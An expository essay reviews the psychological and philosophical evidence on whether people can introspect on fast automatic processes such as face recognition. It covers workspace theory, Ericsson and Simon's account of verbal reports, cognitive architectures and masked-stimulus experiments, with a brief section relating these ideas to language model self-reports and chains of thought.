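# Introspective access to fast automatic cognition, and what it means for AI self-models

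## What it would mean to observe a fast mental process

Introspection is how people learn about their own current or very recent mental states. Most people rely on it to know whether they have a headache or intend to go out. Long before artificial intelligence existed, people disputed how much introspection can reveal about fast, automatic thinking, which takes a fraction of a second and no effort. The same question now arises for language models, which can produce fluent accounts of how they reached an answer.

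A woman who sees a colleague in a railway station knows at once who he is, but if a friend asks how she recognised him, she will probably answer that she just knew. Yet there is a process to explain. *How face perception unfolds over time* (Dobs, Isik and colleagues, 2019) recorded the magnetic fields produced by the brains of 16 people as they looked at photographs of celebrities. Signals that distinguished the age of a face appeared 60 milliseconds after the picture, signals for gender at 72 milliseconds and signals for the particular person at 91. Recognition good enough to act on takes longer. *Fast and Famous* (Barragan-Jason, Besson and colleagues, 2013) used a response deadline to make 101 people answer as fast as they could, and the fastest picked out famous faces in about 360 milliseconds. Allowing for the time needed to decide and lift a finger, the paper concludes that the brain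 has registered familiarity by about 260 milliseconds. *Familiar Face Detection in 180ms* (Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gobbini, 2015), which measured eye movements and used the faces of people the viewers knew personally, found correct responses sooner still.

People with developmental prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces, make a useful contrast because they often work out who someone is and can describe how they did it. One respondent to a 2025 survey, *This condition impacts every aspect of my life*, ranked the cues from most to least stable: voice, tattoos, body shape, hair colour and hairstyle. Portch, Wignall and Bate (2023), in *Why can people with developmental prosopagnosia recognise some familiar faces?*, gave 23 people with the condition a test of famous faces and asked them to explain each success. Another 49 people with ordinary face recognition took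 the same test, but the researchers did not ask them for reasons because they thought meaningful answers were unlikely. That is a sensible guess, though the study did not test it. Some people with prosopagnosia also seem unable to explain their fast recognitions. One of them wrote, about mistakes in such cases, that "the recognition is so quick that I'm not sure why it went wrong".

### Process, product and access

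The judgement "that's my colleague" is a product, and the steps that led to it are the process. The psychologist George Miller held that what appears spontaneously in consciousness is "the result of thinking, not the process of thinking". Nisbett and Wilson adopted this view in a 1977 paper that compared people's stated reasons with the measured causes of their behaviour.

The distinction depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. In *Automaticity*, Moors (2016) treats a process as the transition from an input to an output, and any such transition splits into smaller ones with their own inputs and outputs. If the woman in the station reports that the man seemed familiar before his name came to her, she is reporting an intermediate product, from which she can tell that the process had at least two stages. But she is not aware of the transitions themselves. On Moors's analysis,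 being conscious of a process requires awareness of the input, the output and the transition between them.

Psychologists have defined "automatic" by lack of control, lack of awareness, low demands on attention, speed, or some combination of these. Moors reviews the evidence on whether these features occur together, finds that they often don't, and advises authors to say which ones they mean. Here an automatic process is one that runs without intention and needs little attention, such as recognising a word or striking a practised key. This definition doesn't require the process to be unconscious, because that would decide in advance whether anyone can observe it. Automaticity also comes in degrees. *Stroop effects from newly learned color words* (2015) reports an experiment in which newly learned words for colours at first interfered with naming the ink colour only when the context had primed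 their meaning. After the memory had had time to consolidate, they interfered without priming.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimum conditions for introspection as philosophers use the term: it yields judgements about mental matters, about one's own mind only, and about what is happening now or happened a moment ago. Someone who discovers from a mirror that she looks angry has learned about her own mind, but not by introspection, because anyone in the room could learn it the same way. Many philosophers add that introspection must detect a state that already existed. This excludes self-descriptions that make themselves true, such as silently saying "I am now talking to myself", which cannot be wrong but reveals nothing that existed before the sentence. Even generous accounts of introspection put some of the mind out of its reach, and the Encyclopedia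 gives early visual processing and the detection of speech sounds as standard examples.

Privileged access is knowledge of one's own states that an outsider with the same observable evidence would not have. It can be fallible. A person might have real but imprecise access to her own hesitation and still judge it more accurately than anyone watching her.

Confabulation is a sincere but invented account of one's own mind, built from what seems plausible when access is missing. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, calls the same mechanism "post hoc rationalization". The account may even be right. Suppose the woman in the station says she recognised her colleague by his beard, and the beard was in fact the main cue. She could still have reached that answer by reasoning that people tend to notice beards. An accurate report is therefore not necessarily based on access, and most of the experimental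 difficulty in this field comes from distinguishing reports that are merely accurate from those based on access.

### How long mental steps take

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, arranged human activity on a time scale, with each level about ten times slower than the one below it. *Spanning seven orders of magnitude* (Anderson, 2002) reproduces this scale. The lower levels are the relevant ones for introspection.

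| Typical duration | Newell's unit | Band | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | Neuron | Biological | A nerve impulse |
| 10 milliseconds | Neural circuit | Biological | The interval between the age and gender signals in the face recordings |
| 100 milliseconds | Deliberate act | Cognitive | A key press, or looking at one part of a screen |
| 1 second | Operation | Cognitive | A simple step of reasoning |
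| 10 seconds | Unit task | Cognitive | Rewriting one line of an equation |

The next bands up are the Rational Band, which covers minutes to hours, and the Social Band, which covers days to months. The figures are orders of magnitude, and the durations of real actions vary widely around them.

In the face recordings, the signals for age, gender and identity all appeared within 31 milliseconds, about a third of the time Newell allotted to the simplest deliberate act. If noticing something on purpose takes one such act, nobody can deliberately notice each of those steps separately while it is happening. The steps may still be observable, because a slow observer can learn about a fast event if the event leaves a lasting trace, as a long photographic exposure records a flash of lightning. Whether fast mental steps leave traces that the systems behind speech can use depends on the architecture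 of the mind and cannot be determined from the durations alone.

Slow thinking is easier to describe correctly, so a correct description of it is weaker evidence of introspective access. Newell argued that the more time people have, the more their behaviour reflects their goals and knowledge and the less it reveals about the underlying mechanisms. Someone who correctly explains a minute's work on an equation may therefore be drawing on knowledge of algebra that any competent onlooker shares.

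### Brief stimuli, brief processes and brief experiences

Experiments on fast cognition often use very short stimuli, but Moors warns against inferring that the thinking was equally short. A picture shown for 60 milliseconds can set off a slow process, and a lasting stimulus can set off a quick one.

Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, describe an experiment in which the two durations differ by a factor of about seven. Viewers were shown two small figures within 60 milliseconds, each a pair of vertical bars with one bar shifted slightly to the side, in opposite directions. They saw a single fused figure. A magnetic pulse to the back of the head up to 400 milliseconds later could still change how much each shift contributed to what they saw, so the brain had not finished combining the figures. Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie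 unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, found a similar separation with a moving stream of lines. When the stream contained two opposite shifts, participants did no better than chance at judging which way the lines leaned. Scalp recordings still differed between those trials and trials with only straight lines, and carried information about when the second shift had occurred.

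Herzog and colleagues propose that the brain encodes how long something lasted much as it encodes colour, as a label attached to the finished percept. On that view, a person who correctly reports a 50-millisecond flash did not have an experience lasting 50 milliseconds. Others dispute the theory, but the distinction between the duration a person perceives and the duration of the experience holds even if the theory is wrong. Seeing a very short flash is perception of the outside world, so it gives no evidence that the viewer can observe an equally short step in her own thinking.

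### Four grades of access

A person who claims to have observed a mental step may be claiming any of four things.

The least a person could observe is occurrence, meaning that a step took place at all. The woman in the station has this if she noticed a brief feeling of familiarity before the name came to mind. People can miss even this. A 2025 paper on typing, *Are fluent letter dyads really fluent?*, cites earlier work in which typists were not always aware of correcting their errors.

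Timing is knowing when the step happened and how long it took, for example that the familiarity came half a second before the name. Influence is knowing what affected the result, such as that it depended on his walk but not his coat. Procedure is knowing how the step worked, which for a face might mean knowing that the brain extracted age and gender before identity.

These need not be learned in order. A man with prosopagnosia who runs down his list of cues knows a good deal about influence and procedure, at least for the deliberate part of what he does, but may have no idea how long it took. Conversely, Sackur cites studies in which people could report intermediate steps, such as rehearsing an item in memory or shifting attention while searching a display. Such reports can establish occurrence, and perhaps timing, without revealing how memory or attention works.

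A single mental process has a procedure at several levels. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, uses the example of someone who estimates how common homicide is by seeing how easily examples come to mind. "I tried to think of cases, and it was easy" describes the procedure at a high level. The algorithm that retrieves a case from memory is at a lower level, and Morris thinks people are much less likely to be aware of it. Evidence that people cannot describe the retrieval algorithm would not show that they cannot describe the search for examples.

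### How reports fail

When someone fails to report a mental step, or reports it wrongly, there are several possible causes. The step may never have been available to awareness, just as a word flashed for ten milliseconds and then masked can be too weak to reach awareness whatever the viewer does. Or the step may have been available while the person was attending to something else. Morris's title alludes to an experiment in which people busy with a task failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene, although anyone looking for the gorilla sees it easily. He suggests that many unreported mental events are likewise available but missed because attention is elsewhere. He works within global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely across the mind, but he thinks the idea fits other theories too.

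A person may also notice a step but forget it before anyone asks. Or she may notice it but misdescribe it, because she lacks the right concept or because a more plausible story replaces what she observed. Researchers have had trouble telling such possibilities apart even for the gorilla. Some suspect that people see it but forget it, or that they perceive it without working out what it is.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Directing people's attention inward in advance could help them report a step they would otherwise not attend to, asking sooner could help them report one they would otherwise forget, and asking more careful questions could correct a misdescription. None of these would help with a step that was never available. So when untrained people, asked afterwards, fail to report a process, the experiment shows that they did not report it under those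 conditions. Concluding that nobody could report it requires ruling out the other explanations. Morris also concedes that his evidence for the hopeful reading is circumstantial and that direct tests have hardly begun.

### What counts as proof

Early experimental psychologists relied mainly on introspection, and its history shows why an introspective report cannot establish its own accuracy. Sackur recounts the dispute over whether thoughts can occur without any sensory imagery. Both sides agreed that the question was empirical, but they had only introspective evidence and could not settle it. Cognitive scientists now treat a report as data to explain. When it conflicts with the best account drawn from behaviour and the brain, they favour that account.

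A convincing demonstration of introspective access has to meet three requirements. The subject's report must match an independent measure of the process, such as a reaction time, a brain recording or the effect of an experimental manipulation. It must change when the process changes. And it must be more accurate than the answers of an outside observer who sees the same evidence and answers the same questions about the subject.

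Each requirement covers a weakness in the others. A report can be accurate just because the speaker has a good general theory of how people behave. It can also track changes in the process indirectly. If a task becomes harder and the answer comes more slowly, a person can notice the delay and infer that more thinking went on. Comparing the subject with an outside observer guards against both problems, provided that the comparison is fair. If the observer doesn't know the subject's habits, the subject may do better by remembering past behaviour, without any access to the current process. Outperforming the observer in a fair comparison is good evidence of privileged access, but doing equally well is ambiguous, because a subject may have real access to something that an observer can work out anyway.

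### Self-models and language models

A self-model is a system's internal representation of its own states, abilities or processing, which the system can use for control, report or both. Sackur describes introspection as the part of self-monitoring whose results a person can express. A typist who fixes a slip without noticing uses self-monitoring only for control. A self-model doesn't have to come from introspection. If someone correctly believes from experience that she forgets names, that belief is part of her self-model, but her friends could have told her the same thing.

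A language model is a neural network that calculates which text is likely to come next. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The values computed at each layer are the model's activations. The last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and one run through all the layers is a forward pass. The software selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred passes. Many models generate a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before the answer, and later passes take that text as input. In the terms used for people, the tokens are products, including those in the chain of thought, and the computation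 inside each pass is the process. A chain of thought may therefore describe the computation wrongly, just as a person's explanation may. Later passes also use stored results computed from earlier tokens, so a model's report about itself can draw on more than the visible text. Researchers with access to the network can record all the activations and alter them at will, so they can change the process and check whether the report changes too, far more directly than anyone can with a human brain.

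## Theoretical reasons for thinking fast processes cannot be observed

Much of the case that people cannot observe their own fast thinking rests on theories about how the mind is organised. Four especially influential arguments come from a theory of consciousness, a theory of how people produce verbal reports, a philosopher's theory of the self, and an objection that Auguste Comte raised in 1830. They reach similar conclusions, but not all of them depend on the thinking being fast.

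### The global workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes the brain as many specialised systems working in parallel. Information becomes conscious when a widespread network, the workspace, broadcasts it to all of them at once. This leads to an argument that people cannot observe their fastest mental steps. People can report a mental content only after the brain has broadcast it, and broadcasting begins a few hundred milliseconds after the event that triggers it. Many mental steps finish within tens of milliseconds, so they are over before anyone could report them.

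In *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing* (2006), Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues describe how broadcasting might work. Some neurons, particularly in the parietal, prefrontal and cingulate cortex, have long fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. When activity from a picture or sound reaches these neurons, they send back signals that strengthen it. Above a threshold, the activity keeps strengthening itself until it spreads through the whole network, which is called ignition. Activity just below the threshold dies away. After ignition, the brain can hold the information for much longer than the stimulus lasted, and the systems for speech, planning and long-term memory can all use it.

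Dehaene and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unconscious processing, one in which the stimulus is too weak to reach the workspace and one in which attention is elsewhere.

| | Attention elsewhere | Attention on the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or interrupted stimulus | Subliminal: little activity, which soon fades | Subliminal: activity may reach the level of meaning but does not last |
| Strong stimulus | Preconscious: strong activity in sensory areas, which the person could report if attention turned to it in time | Conscious: activity spreads through the workspace and the person can report it |

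The evidence for the preconscious category comes partly from the attentional blink, in which people miss a word because they are still busy with one that came just before it. In one such experiment, the brain responded as strongly to a missed word as to a seen one for about 180 milliseconds, yet people gave the missed word the lowest visibility rating, which was meant for trials with no word. In studies of this kind, responses to seen and missed stimuli diverge between 200 and 300 milliseconds. People whose attention is elsewhere can miss even something that stays at the centre of their gaze for 700 milliseconds.

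Dehaene and colleagues also explain why people can never report certain kinds of knowledge, and their explanation doesn't depend on speed. The brain stores most of its procedures in the strengths of the connections between neurons, whereas the workspace can pick up only patterns of firing. People can describe the steps of long division, however, and the theory predicts that workspace neurons represent each of those steps explicitly. Some information exists as firing but is spread across too many neurons for the workspace to use. The cells of the primary visual cortex jointly carry enough information to specify a face, but no small group of them represents "face". The systems that control breathing and posture lack the two-way connections they would need to join the workspace.

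### When access begins

Researchers disagree about how long conscious access takes, partly because they disagree about which brain signal marks it. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* (2026) describes the two main candidates. Workspace theorists favour the P3b, a slow positive wave that follows a stimulus by roughly 300 milliseconds or more. The other candidate, the visual awareness negativity, appears over the back of the head about 200 milliseconds after the stimulus.

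Much recent work favours the earlier signal. According to *Perceptual experience in somatosensory temporal discrimination* (2025), studies of vision, hearing and touch converge on an onset between 140 and 220 milliseconds, and the later wave more likely reflects what people do with a percept once they have it. In the experiment reported in *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness* (2026), early signals over the back of the head differed between simple and complex percepts, which counts against the suggestion by defenders of the later signal that the early one marks only the perception of simple features. However, *The performance of mind* (2026) supports the late view, treating brain activity before about 300 milliseconds as unconscious and citing an attentional-blink experiment in which the responses split at around 270. Some percepts take longer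 on either view. In the moving-line experiments of Menétrey and colleagues, the brain combined shapes over several hundred milliseconds before the viewer saw the result.

The exact figure matters little for the argument about introspection, because the signal for identity in the face recordings came at 91 milliseconds, earlier than all of these estimates.

Tests of the workspace theory itself have been less favourable. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) reports an experiment that supporters of both theories helped to design, agreeing beforehand on what would count against each. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the way a network influences itself and places it mainly at the back of the cortex. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and invented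 letters for between half a second and one and a half seconds. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after each picture appeared, and another after it vanished, because the disappearance also changes what the viewer sees.

Recordings from inside the skulls of epilepsy patients gave the clearest test. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. Electrodes in visual areas did pick up responses to the disappearance, so the equipment was probably not at fault. Prefrontal activity also distinguished faces from objects, but not one face or object from another, and it carried little or no information about which way the picture faced, although the viewers could plainly see both its identity and its orientation.

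One of integrated information theory's main predictions failed, and the researchers declined to name a winner. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2026), a review of recordings made inside the skull, finds the same general pattern: sustained activity at the back of the brain and brief frontal activity when a stimulus appears, with only anecdotal evidence of a response when it disappears. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the 2025 results. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe a plan to test the two theories against each other again, this time in monkeys and mice.

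These findings count against a specific account of where and when the brain broadcasts information. They weaken the argument about introspection less, because that argument is about what people can report. Wherever consciousness arises in the brain, a person can describe a mental step only if information about it reaches the systems that produce speech. If percepts become conscious in sensory areas after 150 milliseconds, people may experience more than workspace theorists think, but they still cannot describe anything that doesn't reach those systems.

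### Late reports of early events

The weakest part of the workspace argument is its final inference, that nobody can report a step once it has ended. Dehaene and colleagues themselves suggest that strong but unattended information stays in a sensory buffer for a few hundred milliseconds and can enter the workspace once the workspace is free. They interpret a classic experiment by George Sperling this way. Sperling flashed an array of letters, and after it disappeared, viewers could report whichever row he asked for, though not the whole array. On this reading, the letters stayed in the buffer after the display ended, and attention then selected some of them.

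Later experiments suggest that attention can bring a stimulus into awareness after the stimulus has gone. In *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016) asked people to match the orientation of a stimulus, and drew their attention to it only after it had disappeared. The late cue mostly reduced the number of pure guesses and did little to make the other answers more precise, as one would expect if it made people aware of stimuli they would otherwise have missed altogether.

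In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace is gone*, Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026) flashed a written word for 12 to 48 milliseconds between strings of symbols that disrupted the visual processing of its letters. A spoken word, either related in meaning (as "porcupine" is to "hedgehog") or unrelated, began 215 milliseconds after the written word disappeared. In the first experiment, a related word helped people name the written word at every duration above 12 milliseconds. At the two longest durations, it also helped them tell whether there had been a word at all. But it did not help them say whether the letters were capitals.

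When people named the word correctly, they also knew whether it was in upper or lower case 92.9 per cent of the time after an unrelated spoken word, but 86.3 per cent of the time after a related one. This suggests that the related word sometimes brought back the meaning without the letters. If people had glimpsed a few letters and used the spoken word to guess the rest, they should have known the case equally well after either kind of cue. In a second experiment, people reported the word's position on the screen, and the results were similar, although the related word helped less with naming.

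So an event of less than 50 milliseconds can become reportable a fifth of a second or more after it has ended. But this result concerns perception of a word on a screen, and it suggests a reason why people might not be able to read the traces of their own mental steps in the same way. The word's meaning, a late product of reading, survived, while the visual details the brain had used to derive it were lost. If mental steps behave the same way, people will often recover the result of a fast process after its earlier stages have gone.

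### Short-term memory and practised steps

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) wanted to rehabilitate verbal reports at a time when many psychologists dismissed them all as introspection. Their theory of which reports to trust also gives a reason to think people cannot observe automatic processes. When people describe their thinking, they draw on what is in short-term memory, or on what was once there and has since passed into long-term memory. Recognition and highly practised skills do not put their intermediate results into short-term memory, so people have nothing to base a report on and have to infer one if an experimenter presses them.

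Mental arithmetic illustrates the difference between processes people can report and those they cannot. Someone who adds 3 and 4 has only the numbers and the answer in short-term memory, because she simply recalls the sum. When she multiplies 17 by 45, her short-term memory also holds intermediate results, such as 7 times 45 is 315, and she can report them. Ericsson and Simon thought that short-term memory represents a process in steps no finer than a second or two. Recognising something familiar may take just 50 to 100 milliseconds, and its stages leave no trace in short-term memory. Searching memory for a half-forgotten name takes at least several hundred milliseconds for each association, and it can leave a trail of remembered cues.

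The theory explains the apparent link in these figures between speed and what people can report as an effect of practice. Ericsson and Simon compare practice to compiling a computer program. An interpreter reads and carries out a program one instruction at a time, while a compiler translates the program in advance into a form that the machine can run directly. Practice similarly makes a process faster, typically by about ten times, and stops its intermediate results from passing through short-term memory. Because both effects have the same cause, finding that every fast process is unreportable would not show that speed was the reason.

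Critics can object that the theory is circular. If the main sign that something was in short-term memory is that a person can report it, then the claim that people report what is in short-term memory has little content. Ericsson and Simon admit that they need a model of reporting to interpret the data that will test their models of thinking. They respond by comparing reports with other evidence. An analysis of the arithmetic predicts that 315 will come up, and a person who mentions it unprompted gives better evidence than one who says yes when asked whether she used it.

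Another reply is that automation need not be permanent. A typist can slow down and attend to each finger, which brings the steps back into short-term memory. But she is then observing deliberate typing, which may work differently from fast typing. A better reply is that people can report some steps without changing how they do the task. The shifts of attention during visual search that Sackur mentions may be an example, and they suggest that some quick steps leave something in memory.

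### Rules that a system can use but not read

Soar and ACT-R are computer models of the mind that psychologists use as cognitive architectures, meaning fixed sets of memories and mechanisms in which they can build models of particular tasks. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began to develop Soar in the early 1980s, and John Anderson developed ACT-R. Both store much of their knowledge as rules that specify what to do when working memory contains certain information. These rules can read and change working memory, but both architectures are built so that no rule can read another.

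A simplified model of addition in ACT-R might start with two rules:

- If the goal is to add two numbers, ask memory for their sum.
- If memory has supplied a sum, say it.

Each use of a rule takes about 50 milliseconds, so the answer takes 100 milliseconds plus the time needed for the memory search. In between, the fact that 3 and 4 make 7 sits in a temporary store, where another rule could match it and produce a report. With practice, ACT-R merges the two rules and the fact into one rule that gives 7 when the goal is to add 3 and 4, which is a working version of Ericsson and Simon's compiling analogy. The answer now takes a single 50-millisecond step, and the fact never appears in the store.

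Soar learns in a comparable way. When its rules do not determine what to do next, it creates a subgoal and works through the problem in working memory. It then forms a new rule that leads directly from the original situation to the solution, so the subgoal does not arise the next time. Soar also has an episodic memory that stores snapshots of its working memory, so it can recall what it was doing. The snapshots contain the information that the rules used and produced, but not the rules themselves.

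This limit is a design choice, since programmers could let either system inspect its own rules, as some software can inspect its own code. Anderson separated rules from facts partly because people follow rules they cannot state, such as the grammar of their first language. ACT-R is therefore not independent evidence that people have this limit, but it does show that a mind could work well with procedures it cannot read. Such a mind might still infer one of its rules from a record of its inputs and outputs, but an outsider with the same record could do so too.

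### Why nothing seems to be missing

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger offers an explanation in *Being No One* (2003) of why people seldom notice a gap if so much processing is out of reach. On his account, the brain builds a model of the world and of the person in it, and attention can reach the finished model but not the earlier stages of processing that produced it. People would need some access to those stages to experience the model as a model, and without it they take the model for the thing itself. The woman in the railway station experiences seeing her colleague, not a representation of him that her visual system has assembled. Metzinger calls such a representation transparent, because people look through it without noticing it, as they look through a clean window.

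The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related idea, which the psychologist Alison Gopnik calls the "illusion of expertise". A chess expert sees that a move is strong, and a doctor may suspect cancer at a glance, without noticing how much theory they are drawing on. Gopnik suggests that knowledge of one's own mind feels direct for the same reason. If Gopnik and Metzinger are right, people's feeling that they have observed a whole mental process is poor evidence that they have.

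People do not always mistake the model for the thing, however. Metzinger himself allows for degrees of transparency, and a lucid dreamer knows that her own mind is producing the scene. Several philosophers cited in the Encyclopedia argue that people can also attend to blurred vision, or to the lights that appear when they press on their eyes, as features of their experience, though others dispute this. Even someone who notices that her vision is blurred has learned about a product of visual processing, not how the processing works. These examples therefore do little to weaken Metzinger's claim about the earlier stages.

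That claim needs its own explanation. The early stages might be over before attention can turn to them, or attention might have no connection to the parts of the brain where they occur. A lasting trace would make them observable in the first case but not in the second.

### Comte's objection and the cost of watching

Comte argued that nobody can observe their own reasoning while it is going on. Observation requires an observer and something to observe, and in introspection one organ would have to be both at once. "The thinker cannot divide himself into two", he wrote. This objection applies to slow thought as much as to fast.

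John Stuart Mill replied in 1865 that people can attend to more than one thing at a time, and that even if they couldn't, they could study a thought by remembering it a moment later, while the impression is fresh. William James also recommended this method. Franz Brentano thought that people notice their thoughts in passing while attending to something else, which would not disturb the thoughts. He conceded that this is less exact than careful observation and advised combining it with memory.

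Mill's reply allows a single processor to observe some of its own steps, but only by taking more time. Suppose a task takes ten steps of 50 milliseconds each, or half a second in all. If the processor spends one extra step observing each step of the task, the task takes a full second. If it observes only every fifth step, it adds just 100 milliseconds but misses most of the process. It could never observe everything it did, because observing the ten observing steps would take ten more steps, and so on without end.

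Now suppose that each step leaves a trace as a by-product. The task still finishes after half a second, and the processor then spends ten steps reading the traces. The total work is the same as before, but reading the traces doesn't delay or disturb the task. For this to work, the store has to hold all ten traces, and each has to last half a second if the processor reads them in the order they arose.

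A slow reader can keep a complete record of a fast process if the traces last long enough. If a process has five steps of 10 milliseconds each and the reader needs 50 milliseconds per trace, reading them all takes another 250 milliseconds after the process ends, so the last trace must survive that long. In general, when the reader is no faster than the process, a complete record of *n* steps that each take *r* milliseconds to read requires traces that last *n* × *r* milliseconds. Dehaene and colleagues estimate that the sensory buffer they describe lasts a few hundred milliseconds, which might just be long enough to read a short sequence.

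Memory capacity is a tighter limit. Ericsson and Simon estimated that short-term memory holds perhaps four familiar items and that storing a new item in long-term memory takes eight to ten seconds. On those figures, someone looking back on ten quick, unfamiliar steps would recall only the last few. Storing the traces may also slow the task. If each one took a full step of the processor's time, the task would slow down as much as it does under direct observation.

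Comte's premise that there is only one organ can also be challenged. A brain with many systems working in parallel could use one to monitor another without slowing it down, if the two were connected. In any case, some kinds of reporting may interfere very little with thinking. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that people who say aloud what is already in short-term memory will work slightly more slowly but think in the same way. People who have to explain their thinking must attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, which can change the process.

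Mill's reply deals with interference but leaves the accuracy of memory in doubt. Wilhelm Wundt, who helped to found experimental psychology, pointed out that people who examine a remembered thought cannot discover anything in it that they failed to retain, and may unknowingly mix in elements from other memories. He preferred direct observation by trained observers, at least for simple processes such as seeing a colour, which he believed observation hardly disturbs.

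### Whether speed is the obstacle

We can test which of these arguments depend on speed by imagining that the steps of recognising a face ran ten times more slowly, with the brain's connections and memory unchanged. The identity signal would then appear after 910 milliseconds. Broadcasting would have time to begin during the process, so the argument that the steps end too soon would fail.

Slowing fast processes down would not remove the other obstacles. Procedures that the brain stores in the strengths of its connections would still be unreadable, and an ACT-R rule that took half a second to fire would be no easier for the system to read. The intermediate results of recognition would still bypass short-term memory. If Metzinger's early stages have no connection to attention, slowing them down would not create one. Comte's single processor would still need an extra step to observe each step.

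Speed affects reportability indirectly. When steps follow each other quickly, later ones are more likely to overwrite the traces of earlier ones before other processes can use them, as the symbols disrupted the letters in the word experiments. But even a brief event can be reportable if it leaves a lasting trace within reach of attention and speech, and even a slow event is not reportable without one. People can sometimes name a word shown for 48 milliseconds, even when the cue that helps them comes a fifth of a second too late. They cannot report the activity of the brain systems that control their breathing, although each breath takes several seconds.

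## Experiments with brief stimuli and fast movements

Experimenters have two common ways of studying mental processes that are too quick to follow. They can show someone a picture so briefly that she barely sees it and ask what she saw, or record a fast movement and compare it with what she says about it. Experiments with brief pictures mainly test how well people know what they have perceived. Experiments with movements come closer to testing how well they know the process itself, because a hand can respond to an event some time before the person reports it, and researchers can time both.

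### Masked pictures and bets

A mask is a pattern shown in the same place as a picture, just before or after it, that makes the picture harder to see. *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, 2007) reports that when the mask comes second, people miss the picture unless the delay is longer than about 50 milliseconds. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* reviews recordings from single neurons in monkeys, which suggest that this happens because the mask cuts short the later activity that a picture causes but leaves the first sweep of signals through the visual system largely intact. The brain can therefore keep processing a picture that the person cannot report, and some experiments suggest that this processing extends to the meaning of a word and the preparation of a movement.

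*Temporal processes in prime–mask interaction* points out that complete unawareness is difficult both to achieve and to prove. One reason is that "unseen" can be a relative term. Someone who has just looked at several clear pictures may call a faint one unseen even though she glimpsed it.

Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, avoided this problem by asking people to bet. Each trial had two rapid sequences of masks. In the middle of one, a patch of stripes leaning left or right appeared for 33 to 40 milliseconds, while the other had only a blank. Viewers said which way the stripes leaned in each sequence, guessing if necessary, and bet on the answer they thought more likely to be right. If people can perceive the stripes without being aware of them, they should sometimes judge the tilt better than chance while betting on the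 blank sequence half the time.

Peters and Lau found no sign of this in their nine viewers, who began to bet on the right sequence as soon as the stripes were strong enough for them to judge the tilt. Three of the viewers repeated the experiment knowing that one sequence was blank and getting feedback on their bets, with the same result. In an accompanying survey, 94 per cent of respondents said they believed in subliminal perception, but 64 per cent thought nobody had convincingly shown that people can discriminate things they are not aware of.

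One result did look like a gap between perception and awareness. When viewers judged the tilt correctly 75 per cent of the time, they bet on the sequence with the stripes only about 69 per cent of the time. To test whether this was a failure of introspection, Peters and Lau built a mathematical model of an ideal viewer, who makes the best possible use of noisy evidence. For each sequence, the model calculates the probability of each tilt and chooses the more likely one. It uses the probability of the chosen tilt as its confidence, and bets on the sequence where that confidence is higher.

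Even this ideal viewer sometimes bets on the blank. Random noise in the blank sequence might make a left tilt seem 80 per cent likely, while faint stripes in the other sequence make a right tilt seem only 70 per cent likely. The ideal viewer then judges the stripes correctly but bets on the wrong sequence. The bet depends on two noisy impressions and the judgement of the stripes on only one, so some shortfall in betting is unavoidable. The model's shortfall was about as large as the human viewers'. When Peters and Lau added noise to the model's betting, it fitted the human data less well. But the smallest amount they tried barely changed the fit, so people may still lose a little information between perceiving and betting.

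The result does not rule out every kind of unconscious perception. A masked picture might still speed up a later response, as in subliminal priming experiments. But *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* lists several other studies in which people's reports of awareness and their performance changed together.

Peters and Lau describe their finding as introspective access to perceptual *processes*, but their viewers judged a product of those processes, namely how likely an answer was to be right. This requires little knowledge of the process, since the model's optimal bets depend only on the final probabilities and not on any record of how they were calculated. A person who bets well may likewise know how good her answer is without knowing how her visual system extracted a tilt from the stripes.

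### Exposures of a few milliseconds

Masks make it difficult to determine how much exposure a picture needs, because the brain has to process the mask too. Experiments on most ordinary screens need masks because the shortest exposure these screens can produce is about 7 to 16 milliseconds, which is long enough for people to identify a complex image.

*Minimal exposure durations reveal visual processing priorities for different stimulus attributes* (Lanfranco, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with a display that can show pictures for less than a millisecond. In the first experiment, 32 people saw a face on one side of the screen and a scrambled version of it on the other, for 0.8 to 6.2 milliseconds. They reported which side the face was on and whether it looked fearful or neutral, and then rated how clearly they had seen it.

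| Shortest exposure | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.7 milliseconds | Viewers located most kinds of face better than chance, and their clarity ratings for upright faces began to match their accuracy |
| 4.4 milliseconds | Viewers located upright faces better than upside-down ones, a sign that the brain was processing the face as a whole |
| 5.3 milliseconds | Viewers identified expressions better on upright faces, a sign of processing specific to emotion |

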